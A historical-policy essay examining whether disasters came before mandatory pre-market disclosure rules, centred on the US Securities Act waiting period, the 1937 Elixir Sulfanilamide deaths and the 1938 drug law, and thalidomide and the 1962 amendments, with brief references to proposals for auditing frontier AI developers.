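# Disasters and scandals that preceded mandatory pre-market disclosure in drugs, securities, nuclear power and pathogen research

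## What pre-market disclosure is and how to test whether disaster comes first

Pre-market disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to a regulator or the public before selling a product or beginning a hazardous activity. In the United States, a drug maker must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new drug application, which contains evidence on safety and efficacy, before it sells a medicine. A company that wants to raise money from the public must file its accounts and a description of its business. An electricity company that wants to build a reactor must submit a safety analysis, and a laboratory that wants to hold anthrax bacteria must register with the government.

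Popular histories attach a disaster or scandal to each of these rules. For drugs, they cite the deaths in 1937 from a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused around 1960, and the later discovery that companies had withheld unfavourable trial results. They cite the stock market crash of 1929 for securities law, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for nuclear power, and the anthrax letters of 2001 for pathogen research. Many writers conclude from this that governments demand information in advance only after the lack of it has hurt people. Whether that conclusion holds depends a good deal on how one defines disclosure and disaster.

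### Disclosure, approval and the moment a duty begins

Under pre-market approval, a product or activity may not go ahead until a regulator approves it. A disclosure requirement alone is less strict, as the US Securities Act of 1933 shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains that registration exists so that investors, not the government, can judge whether a security is worth buying. A company with dismal prospects may sell its shares as long as it describes those prospects truthfully. The SEC can block a sale because information is missing or false, but not because the investment is poor. Section 23 of the Act, reproduced in Justia's *§77w. Unlawful representations* (2019), provides that registration is neither a finding that the registration statement is accurate nor an approval of the security, and forbids anyone to tell a buyer otherwise.

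Writers on regulation often confuse pre-market disclosure with pre-market approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the companies that build the most capable AI models, dates mandatory pre-market approval of drugs to the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. But the 1938 drug law let a maker sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time, and Congress did not require FDA approval until 1962.

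It also matters who receives the information. The SEC notes that registration statements for securities become public shortly after a company files them, so analysts, journalists and competitors can look for errors. When only a regulator receives the information, its usefulness depends on the regulator's staff, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to build and keep enough technical expertise, in AI and elsewhere. But confidentiality protects trade secrets, and a public register of pathogens would show thieves where they are kept. A law can also require that the regulator receive the full file and the public a summary.

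Disclosure duties also begin at different stages. The Securities Act ties its duty to sale. Section 5, in the text that GovInfo publishes, makes it unlawful to offer a security to buyers before filing a registration statement. That suits a product that endangers people only when they buy it. A new drug can injure trial volunteers years before a pharmacy stocks it, so a duty that begins at sale comes too late for them. A flaw in a reactor's design is far cheaper to correct before construction than after. A pathogen is dangerous even in the freezer, and the laboratory that owns it may never sell anything, so the duty has to begin at possession. The word "pre-market" therefore covers some activities that have no market. A duty that began at release would similarly miss the internal deployment of AI, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation before or without release to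 customers.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period is a fixed time after filing during which the regulator may object. If it does not object, the filer may proceed when the period ends. This gives the regulator more power than disclosure alone, but less than a requirement for approval. Section 8 of the Securities Act, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets the period at twenty days. The example of an invented company, Alder Mills, which wants to sell shares to pay for a new factory, shows how the period works.

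Alder files its registration statement on day 0. Before then, it may not lawfully offer the shares to the public. From day 0 it may look for buyers, within limits, but may not complete a sale. If the statement looks incomplete or inaccurate on its face, the Commission has until day 10 to send Alder a notice, and it must offer a hearing within ten days of that notice. It can then issue an order that keeps the statement from taking effect until Alder corrects it. If the Commission waits until day 10 to send the notice, it has almost no time to spare, because without an order the statement takes effect automatically on day 20 and Alder may sell the shares.

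Suppose instead that Alder finds a mistake on day 12 and amends the statement without the Commission's consent. The law then treats the whole statement as if Alder had filed it on day 12, so it takes effect on day 32. If the Commission consents to the amendment, the effective date stays at day 20. The Commission may also shorten the wait when it thinks the public already has enough information. If it learns in the sixth month, after the statement has taken effect, that the statement contained a material falsehood, it can give notice, offer a hearing and issue a stop order, which suspends the statement until Alder corrects it.

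In an approval system, Alder would still lack permission to sell on day 20 if the regulator had not responded. A slow or understaffed regulator therefore harms different people under the two systems. Under a waiting period it harms buyers, because a flawed filing goes through once the time runs out. Under approval, the regulator can delay a sound filing indefinitely, which harms the company and any customers who would have benefited from the product.

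### Focusing events and the claim that regulation follows tragedy

Political scientists call the events in the popular histories "focusing events", meaning sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that move a problem up the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. In the theory, as summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), policy-making has three largely separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. A new policy becomes possible when somebody joins the streams during a short "window". Bad statistics alone are often not enough to open one. Problems need what Kingdon calls "a little push", which might be a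 disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policy maker's personal experience.

This idea of an event is very broad, and Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster* to study earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents systematically. In Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community, and the public and policy makers learn of the event at virtually the same time. Because possible harm is enough, the definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm in a given place but caused none, or caused it only on a small scale.

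Events are called "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract. Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, that the theory explains events only in retrospect. The number of people affected is not enough to predict an event's influence either. Birkland expected events that affected many people to put more pressure on elected officials than events that affected few, but found otherwise, according to the University at Albany's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*.

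Attention does not guarantee a law. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly capture the agenda and seldom change policy. They also cite research in which accumulated experience opened opportunities for policy change but single events rarely did. Birkland similarly argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create a policy by itself.

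The belief that regulation follows tragedy predates this literature and makes a stronger claim. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, calls it a commonplace among scholars. The study uses political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's term "tragedy narrative" for the story in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public grows angry and politicians respond. (In the rival account, capture theory, regulation serves the industries it covers.) The triggers scholars cite include the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which was clearly a disaster, but also Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and the slow accumulation of thalidomide births. A novel is not an event in Birkland's sense, and an epidemic that takes years to come to light fits his definition poorly at best.

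Securities markets provide the longest record of evidence. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation*, Banner (1997) concluded from three hundred years of English and American history that new regulation comes from crashes. Every securities regulation that England adopted or even proposed in the eighteenth century came right after a sustained fall in prices, and New York's 1792 law followed a crash that year. New technologies such as the telegraph and telephone did not lead to a burst of rules. Banner argues that people are always suspicious of speculators, but while prices are rising, too many people are making money for restrictions to win support. A crash removes that opposition. Banner calls this a general trend and allows for exceptions in both directions. For example, the article lists price falls in 1758–62 but no corresponding parliamentary proposal.

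Writers on AI have taken up the claim that disaster comes first because they want AI to be an exception. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how a government might require developers to prove a model safe before deployment, and suggests that the United States may now be in a period like the quiet one before the sulfanilamide deaths. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, and expresses hope that AI can do so without a catastrophe. The same passage mentions the Air Commerce Act of 1926, a partial exception, which aviation industry leaders promoted because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards.

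"Regulation follows tragedy" can mean that a tragedy usually came first, that the tragedy caused the regulation, or that without a tragedy there would have been no regulation. Banner's dates are good evidence that crashes come first and weaker evidence that crashes cause the rules, but they cannot show that nothing else would have caused them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that, in Kingdon's theory, a crisis can open a policy window, but so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who push a proposal from within or around government. The anecdotes also need to be checked against cases that nobody chose for their drama, and *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* attempts this for financial markets.

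### Four questions to put to each case

Testing whether disaster came first requires knowing what rules existed before the event. The law may have had no relevant duty, one that nobody enforced, or one that covered a neighbouring activity but not the one involved. An event can produce a new system in an unregulated industry, but in a regulated one it can only tighten, extend or rearrange the existing rules. Popular accounts tend to leave out the earlier rules, which makes a disaster look like the beginning of regulation when it came partway through.

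One test is whether a bill was already waiting when the disaster happened. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait" with solutions at hand until a suitable problem comes along. The 1938 drug law fits this description. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes how the agency, journalists and consumer groups pressed a reluctant Congress for a bill to replace the 1906 law after Franklin Roosevelt took office, years before anyone died from Elixir Sulfanilamide. When a bill was already waiting, the disaster may explain why Congress acted that year, but not where the idea came from.

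The best evidence of what an event added to the law is a comparison between the bill as it stood the day before the event and the statute that the legislature passed. If the two match, the event added only votes. If the statute contains a duty that no earlier draft had, the evidence that the event produced that duty is much stronger. The passage of a law proves little by itself because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, many post-disaster laws only increase funding for existing programmes, with no inquiry into what went wrong.

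Would the new rule have prevented the event? The answer has to be a guess, but often a fairly safe one. A duty to hand over test results helps only if somebody has run the tests or the law requires them. A filing requirement does not stop someone who would ignore it, and a rule that covers only new products leaves old ones on the market. If the rule would not have prevented the event, the event may still have caused the law politically, but it is a poor argument that the law is useful.

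### A strict and a loose sense of "prior catastrophe"

In the strict sense, a prior catastrophe is mass harm from the same kind of product or activity, in the same country, within the ten years before the rule. Mass harm includes financial ruin as well as death and injury, because otherwise no securities law could qualify. In the loose sense, a prior catastrophe is any publicised harm or scandal, in any country and at any time before the rule.

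The strict definition requires mass harm, which excludes near misses. It also requires the disaster to have happened in the same country, which excludes foreign disasters, even though these can clearly move opinion. Birkland notes, for example, that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan reopened arguments about nuclear power in the United States and Europe. The ten-year limit is a compromise between the two years in which Birkland looked for an event's effects and the twenty-five years that DeLeo and colleagues studied because, they argued, policy often takes a decade or more to change.

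A longer time limit includes laws that took years to pass after a disaster, but it also includes more coincidences. Suppose an industry has serious accidents at random, once every ten years on average, and they have no influence on lawmaking. The chance that at least one accident falls in the *t* years before any given law is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), or about 18% for two years, 63% for ten and 92% for twenty-five. Even under the strict test, most laws in such an industry would have a "prior catastrophe", and under the loose test, which has no time limit, practically all of them would.

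The two senses can give different answers about the same law. The sulfanilamide deaths satisfy both, since the drug killed more than 100 people in the United States the year before Congress acted. Thalidomide satisfies the loose sense, but most of its victims were abroad, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of abnormal births it caused in the United States at 17. Unless 17 births count as mass harm, no catastrophe in the strict sense preceded the 1962 amendments. The claim that such rules always follow a disaster could then be true only in the loose sense, in which it is very hard to refute because almost every industry has had a scandal of some kind.

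## The 1937 sulfanilamide deaths and the first US drug safety filings

### The elixir and its recall

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, which treat bacterial infections, and by 1937 doctors had been prescribing it safely for some time as a tablet or powder. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, describes how the company responded. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments. The law did not require the company to test the mixture on animals or look up the solvent, and nobody there did either, although several medical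 journals had already published reports that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that patients were dying after taking an unfamiliar sulfanilamide mixture, and the AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA heard of the deaths on 14 October from a New York physician. When its inspectors reached Bristol, they found that Massengill already knew and had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, without telling them that it could kill.

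The FDA made Massengill send a blunter message and put almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search. They checked 20,000 sales slips in one establishment and questioned 200 travelling salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. They recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. Patients had drunk the rest, less than six gallons. More than 100 of them died in 15 states, and many were children with sore throats.

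The government had a weak legal basis for seizing the drug. Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, if it met its own standard of strength and its label was not false. But pharmacists used "elixir" only for a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's product contained none, so the government made 25 seizures for misbranding. Ballentine concludes that if the company had called its product a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it and many more people would probably have died. That may overstate the importance of the name. Much of the recovery depended on newspaper and radio warnings, state officials and willing doctors, and the FDA could have called on all of them whatever the product's name.

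### Why the death counts differ

Cavers, writing five months after the new law passed, gives the death toll as "at least 73, perhaps over 90". Most later writers say 105. The lower figures come from the government's investigation while it was still under way. In December 1937 *Time* reported that the FDA had attributed 73 deaths directly to the drug, and had not yet established that the drug alone caused another 20. Everyone who took the elixir was already ill, so a death did not by itself prove poisoning.

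Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, puts the total at 105 deaths, and Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, counts 71 adults among them, which leaves 34 children. The total of 105 is twelve more than the FDA's confirmed and doubtful cases combined, so it presumably includes deaths that investigators had not found by December. Some doctors hid deaths. One in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five patients and that none had died. The inspector asked around the town and learned that four had. He found one victim's bottle on the grave, where the family had left the man's medicines, as was the local custom.

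### Five years of bills

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 Act for more than four years when the first elixir left Bristol. Rexford Tugwell, then Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, started the work in early 1933 after Walter Campbell, head of the FDA, confirmed to him how weak the old law was. (The FDA was then part of the Department of Agriculture.) Cavers, a law professor at Duke University, helped draft the bill and calls himself "a biased judge" of its history. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it as S. 1944 on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand.

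S. 1944 covered food, drugs, cosmetics and the advertising of all three. It classed a drug as adulterated if it was or might be dangerous to health when used as the label directed. This would have given the FDA a proper ground for seizing a poisonous medicine, but only once the medicine was on the market. The bill did not require makers to file anything before selling a drug. Cavers explains that the drafters had to improve the law within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after they had happened. In Cavers's view, a licensing system would have protected consumers far better if it had been feasible. But Congress would not have accepted one, and it was doubtful whether anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of running it.

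Even this more modest bill met strong resistance. Nearly every member of the House had food or drug businesses in his district, and newspapers and magazines depended on advertising from those businesses. Copeland made concessions and introduced new versions (S. 2000 and S. 2800 in 1934, and S. 5 in 1935), but three disputes kept coming up.

One concerned seizures. When the FDA thought a product was dangerous or a gross fraud, it seized stocks in many places at once, and the maker had to defend itself in courts all over the country. Makers of packaged remedies wanted to limit the FDA to a single seizure until it had won a case. Senators Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, and Bennett Clark of Missouri, home of the maker of Listerine, supported them. In the spring of 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for Bailey's amendment, which allowed only one seizure of a misbranded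 product unless it was "imminently dangerous to health". That exception would have covered Elixir Sulfanilamide but not Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics. Banbar was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The 1938 Act allowed multiple seizures if the government had probable cause to believe that a product was dangerous or its label seriously misleading, and Cavers thought this compromise made the limit harmless.

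The dispute over advertising was between the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed false advertising and did not want to share the job. The FTC's critics pointed out that it could only order an advertiser to stop, so a company risked nothing by lying until it was caught. By June 1936 the House and Senate had both passed versions of S. 5 and disagreed mainly over which agency should control advertising. Copeland proposed that the FDA should control only advertising that affected health. The House rejected the compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died. The dispute ended in March 1938, when Congress passed the Wheeler-Lea Act, a separate law that strengthened the FTC's powers and left food and drug advertising under its control.

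Apple growers objected to a provision on poisons in food because they sprayed their trees with lead arsenate, and some of it stayed on the fruit. Under the 1906 Act, the government had to convince a jury that the tiny amount on a particular shipment was dangerous, which was very hard. The new bill allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set a legal limit, after which the government would need to prove only that a shipment exceeded it. The International Apple Association wanted judges to be able to overrule the Secretary on the scientific facts. In the spring of 1938 a House committee partly met this demand by adding a procedure under which any one of more than 80 district courts could block a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, replied that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than passing the bill with this procedure. The House passed the bill anyway on 1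 June, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the procedure.

By this time more than half a year had passed since the sulfanilamide deaths, and the bill still faced opposition. The FDA credits the public outcry with getting the bill through Congress, while Ballentine claims only that the deaths hastened its passage. Cavers's account supports Ballentine's claim at most. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the public never took much interest in it. Judging by its index, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress.

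The end of the quarrel over advertising may also explain why the bill passed in 1938. The Senate had already passed S. 5 in March 1937, six months before the first deaths, and the bill had failed in 1936 because of that quarrel. Congress settled the quarrel in March 1938, and the House committee reported S. 5 the following month. The deaths probably made members less willing to let the bill fail again, but it might well have passed that year without them.

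### The clause that Congress added

The evidence that the deaths changed what the law required is much stronger. Neither S. 1944 nor the version of S. 5 that the Senate passed in March 1937 required anyone to file safety information before selling a drug. Cavers calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for the addition of this requirement.

On 16 and 18 November 1937 the Senate and the House passed resolutions asking for an account of the deaths. The U.S. Secretary of Agriculture provided one, which a medical journal reprinted as *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938). During the short special session that autumn, Copeland introduced S. 3073, which would have banned the sale across state lines of any drug not generally recognised as safe, unless the packer held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture finding that the drug was "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky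 introduced a similar but more complete bill, H.R. 9341, in the House.

S. 3073 would have required pre-market approval, because a company could not sell a drug without notice from the Secretary. The Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938, but the House committee had instead put Chapman's bill, with minor changes, into S. 5, and Congress enacted that version as section 505. Section 505 let a company start selling after sixty days if it heard nothing from the government, a waiting period like the one Congress had imposed on new securities in 1933.

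Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills, including the original S. 1944. The FDA could then have seized the elixir for being dangerous rather than for being misnamed, but only after people had begun to take it. His judgement is believable because he had helped to write S. 1944 and had every reason to blame the deaths on those who had blocked it. It also means that the delay had one good effect. If the House had accepted Copeland's compromise in 1936, the country would have had a new drug law with no filing requirement, and reformers would have had to reopen it a year later.

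Efforts to regulate sulfanilamide began before the deaths. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP), medical journals had warned that companies were selling the drug widely with little research on its toxicity. The FDA surveyed the drug's manufacturers in the summer of 1937, and an outline for regulating it followed. AIHP does not explain what the outline would have required. The concern was about sulfanilamide itself, not the solvents companies might mix with it, so the plan might not have stopped the elixir even if the FDA had acted sooner.

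### What section 505 required

Section 505 of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) applied to any "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the use described on its label. A drug that experts had come to recognise as safe through testing still counted as new until people had used it outside the tests to a material extent or for a material time. The definition excluded drugs that the 1906 Act had covered before the new law passed, if their labels had made the same claims about use at that time. The Secretary also had to exempt drugs that qualified experts were using only for research.

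The maker of a new drug had to send the Secretary an application, in practice to the FDA, containing:

- full reports of any investigations into whether the drug was safe
- a full list of its components and a full statement of its composition
- a full description of how and where the company made, processed and packed it
- samples of the drug and its components, if the Secretary asked for them
- specimens of the proposed labels

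The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary wrote to the company before then to postpone the date, to no later than 180 days after filing. To refuse the application, he had to notify the company, offer a hearing and issue an order before it took effect. The FDA therefore had less than sixty days to find a problem unless the date was postponed.

The Secretary had to refuse the application if the company had not tested the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods, or if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. He also had to refuse it if the manufacturing methods were too poor to keep the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity constant, or if he had too little information to decide whether the drug was safe. Lack of effectiveness was not a ground for refusal until Congress added it in *Public Law 87-781*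 (1962).

Of the grounds for refusing a drug, the lack of adequate tests mattered most for a company like Massengill. On its face, the filing requirement covered only reports of investigations already made, so a company that had made none would have had nothing to send. That requirement alone would have given companies a reason not to test. But because the Secretary had to refuse a drug without adequate tests, the Act in effect required companies to carry them out.

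If the Secretary refused an application, the company could appeal to a federal district court within sixty days, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. After a drug went on sale, the Secretary could suspend its application if clinical experience or new tests showed it was unsafe, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. A company that sold a new drug without an effective application risked a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in prison, or $10,000 and three years if it had a previous conviction or intended to defraud. The government could also seize and destroy the drug.

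The information went to the government, not the public. The Act made it an offence to reveal trade secrets about a method or process learned from an application, except to department officials or a court. It also barred companies from mentioning in labels or advertising that an application had taken effect, so that buyers would not mistake the lack of an objection for an endorsement. The FDA now describes the 1938 rule as "pre-market approval". This is correct in that a company had to show that its drug was safe, but it leaves out that an application took effect if the agency did not respond.

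If section 505 had been in force in 1937 and Massengill had filed an application for its elixir on 1 July, the company would have had to list diethylene glycol as a component and would have had no safety tests to report. Sulfanilamide's familiarity would not have exempted the elixir, because the definition of a new drug depended on the whole composition, including the solvent. An official who read the file and looked up the solvent would have had ample grounds to refuse the application. If no official had read it in time, it would have taken effect on 30 August, and Massengill could have begun shipping in early September, as it did in 1937.

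The rule would therefore probably have prevented the deaths, but only if the company had filed an application and the FDA had reviewed it properly. The company would have had to decide for itself whether its drug was new. Its owner, Samuel Massengill, might have been too confident to think an application necessary, since he insisted after the deaths that he could not have foreseen them. The Act's labelling rules would not have been a substitute for a filing, because they required companies to name only a drug's active ingredients and certain other listed substances. Diethylene glycol was not on the list, and a solvent is not normally an active ingredient.

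Congress evidently considered the new rule in section 505 urgent. It applied as soon as Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, while most of the Act came into force a year later.

### Earlier poisonings and the case for reform

Other medicines had killed Americans before Elixir Sulfanilamide did, while the bill was already before Congress. Campbell listed several in a statement after the elixir deaths, which Ballentine quotes. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had caused deaths and blindness and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a painkiller taken for rheumatism, had killed patients by damaging their livers. Thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned others. Since 1933 the FDA had publicised harmful products in a travelling display of labels, advertisements and photographs that a columnist nicknamed the "Chamber of Horrors". None of this had persuaded Congress to pass the bill or add a filing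 requirement.

The number of victims does not obviously explain the difference, since nobody had counted the earlier ones properly. Campbell said that the damage to public health could not be estimated accurately. The elixir deaths were easier to understand and much harder to dispute, because they happened within about two months and came from one product of one company, and a laboratory had identified the poison within days. Liver damage from a painkiller appears in one patient at a time, and a doctor may blame something else. In Birkland's terms, the elixir was a focusing event, while dinitrophenol and cinchophen were continuing problems that came to light gradually.

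People also disagreed about who was to blame for the elixir. Massengill said his company had made no manufacturing error and had been meeting a legitimate demand from the medical profession. According to AIHP, articles in the pharmacy trade press mostly blamed either the doctors who prescribed the elixir or its manufacturer. *Time* quoted a federal agent who said Massengill's staff mixed drugs together and sold them "if they don't explode". Neither explanation required a new system of drug control, because a careless company could be prosecuted and the medical profession could deal with doctors who were at fault.

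Campbell blamed the law, complaining that the FDA had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He said that such deaths would continue because manufacturers were bringing out new and relatively untried drugs almost daily. *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, says that the Secretary of Agriculture's report likewise presented the deaths as avoidable and as proof that the law had to change. The report included a photograph and a letter in which the mother of a girl who had died asked Roosevelt to prevent "such sales of drugs that will take little lives".

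Campbell and his department had been asking for more power since 1933, so they had an interest in blaming the deaths on weak law. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of political scientist Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA, credits the book with documenting how the agency's officials exploited opportunities to widen their influence. But Campbell was right that Massengill could legally sell an untested poison, and a successful prosecution would have left the next company free to do the same.

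This history fits awkwardly with the tragedy narrative, in which public anger forces politicians to act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* traces that narrative at least as far back as Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. There was grief and anger in 1937, but officials already had a bill ready and explained to Congress why the deaths called for it.

In his statement, Campbell asked for a law requiring medicines to be safe when used as directed. Read literally, S. 1944 had offered that in 1933, and section 505 went further by requiring companies to produce evidence before selling a new drug. Section 505 did less about the older medicines on his list. Cinchophen was already on sale as a treatment for rheumatism, so its makers did not have to file anything as long as they kept to the claims on their old labels. To remove it from the market, the FDA still had to show that it was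 dangerous when used as directed.

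## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Under section 505 of the 1938 Act, a company could sell a new drug sixty days after applying unless the government objected. In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced in West Germany in 1957. Pharmacies there sold it without a prescription to adults and children, and many women took it for morning sickness. Warsh (2018) dates Merrell's application to 12 September and explains that its glowing reports from Europe made it look routine. The FDA assigned the application to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work six weeks earlier.

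### Kelsey and the sixty-day letters

If the FDA had not replied, Merrell could have begun selling the drug on 11 November 1960, in time for Christmas, which the company considered the best season for sedatives. Kelsey's *Autobiographical Reflections*, published by the FDA, describes how reviewers handled the sixty-day deadline. A reviewer could declare an application incomplete but had to list what was wrong with it. On the fifty-ninth day, somebody checked that a letter had gone out for any application that raised concern. Kelsey had heard that the agency once missed the deadline, which made a drug legal to sell by default.

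All three people who reviewed thalidomide found problems. Lee Geismar, a chemist who had trained in Germany, noticed that Merrell had mistranslated some of the German papers. Jiro Oyama, a pharmacologist, pointed out that animals might tolerate huge doses only because they absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey read the doctors' reports, about thirty as she remembered it, and thought most were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She asked for better evidence. Merrell sent more, but the reviewers found that inadequate too, and the company had to resubmit.

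None of these objections concerned birth defects. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. This seemed a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had evidently seen the letter too but did not mention it until Kelsey asked. On 25 May she wrote to him that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly, an accusation Murray thought slightly libellous.

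The neuritis led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors at the FDA already knew that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some newborn girls. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company would not run a longer study but offered a warning on the label. Murray argued that Europeans had used the drug so widely that somebody would have noticed any problem.

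Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents and doctors of deformed babies. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, but the proportion rose to half when Lenz asked about the drug by name. On 15 November 1961, he told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide was causing the deformities. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently reached the same conclusion and told Distillers, the company that made the drug for Britain.

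On 30 November Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was taking thalidomide off the market. Kelsey admits she was very surprised, because her objections had been theoretical. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, almost eighteen months after filing it. The 1938 Act let the government postpone a decision for at most 180 days, but the FDA had never accepted the application as complete.

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, claims that Kelsey had lost some of Merrell's papers and kept asking for more information partly to hide this. Its only source is Solomon Steiner, whom it describes as her colleague at the drug company Lederle after her career at the FDA. But according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she stayed at the FDA until she was 90. Lost papers also would not explain the other two reviewers' objections.

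### The drug that was already in use

While Kelsey was holding back the application, Merrell sent more than 2.5 million free thalidomide tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. The 1938 Act exempted drugs used only for research, and hardly any federal rules governed how companies tested them on people. Merrell told its salesmen to present the drug as almost ready for approval, and some doctors were told not to bother much about keeping records. Kelsey concluded that the real purpose of the distribution was to make doctors familiar with a product they would soon be prescribing.

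The FDA knew of only thirty or forty investigators. When it asked Merrell to check for neuritis among American patients, the wording of its letter let the company list only doctors whose patients had taken the drug for several months, leaving out more than a thousand others. Merrell's first warning after the German withdrawal, sent on 5 December 1961, also went only to the doctors on that list.

Officials became suspicious only in March 1962, when Merrell mentioned a later and wider mailing. On 6 April Helen Taussig, a Johns Hopkins heart specialist who had just visited German clinics, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories of the affected children. Five days later the FDA demanded the names of everyone who had received the drug. The full list arrived on 25 April, almost five months after Murray's call about the German withdrawal. Inspectors then had to visit each doctor to collect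 leftover tablets and ask about pregnant patients.

Seventeen births of deformed babies in the United States were linked to thalidomide. About ten of the mothers had received the drug from American doctors, and the others had obtained it abroad. Estimates of how many pregnant women took Merrell's tablets range from at least 207 to more than 600, and the records are so poor that the true number may never be known. Kelsey did not think there were many more deformed babies, but she pointed out that nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused.

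The free distribution may have delayed the discovery in Germany. H. Weicker, a researcher there, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the same deformities. The only reports came from Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he expected cases all over the country if the drug was to blame. Kelsey recalls that he therefore ruled it out.

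### A bill about drug prices

The 1962 amendments began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper. Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. FDA historian John Swann explains in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that Kefauver was looking to patent law to lower prices, and the question of whether drugs worked came up along the way. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, quotes a drug company's former medical director, who told the subcommittee that the trouble with drug makers was that "they market so many of their failures".

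The argument at the hearings was economic. A company could make a small change to an existing drug, patent the result and use exaggerated claims to persuade doctors that it was better. Doctors were not sceptical enough, partly because they did not pay for the drug, so patients paid high prices for something of little value. Requiring proof that a drug worked was meant to save patients money, and nobody designed the requirement with birth defects in mind.

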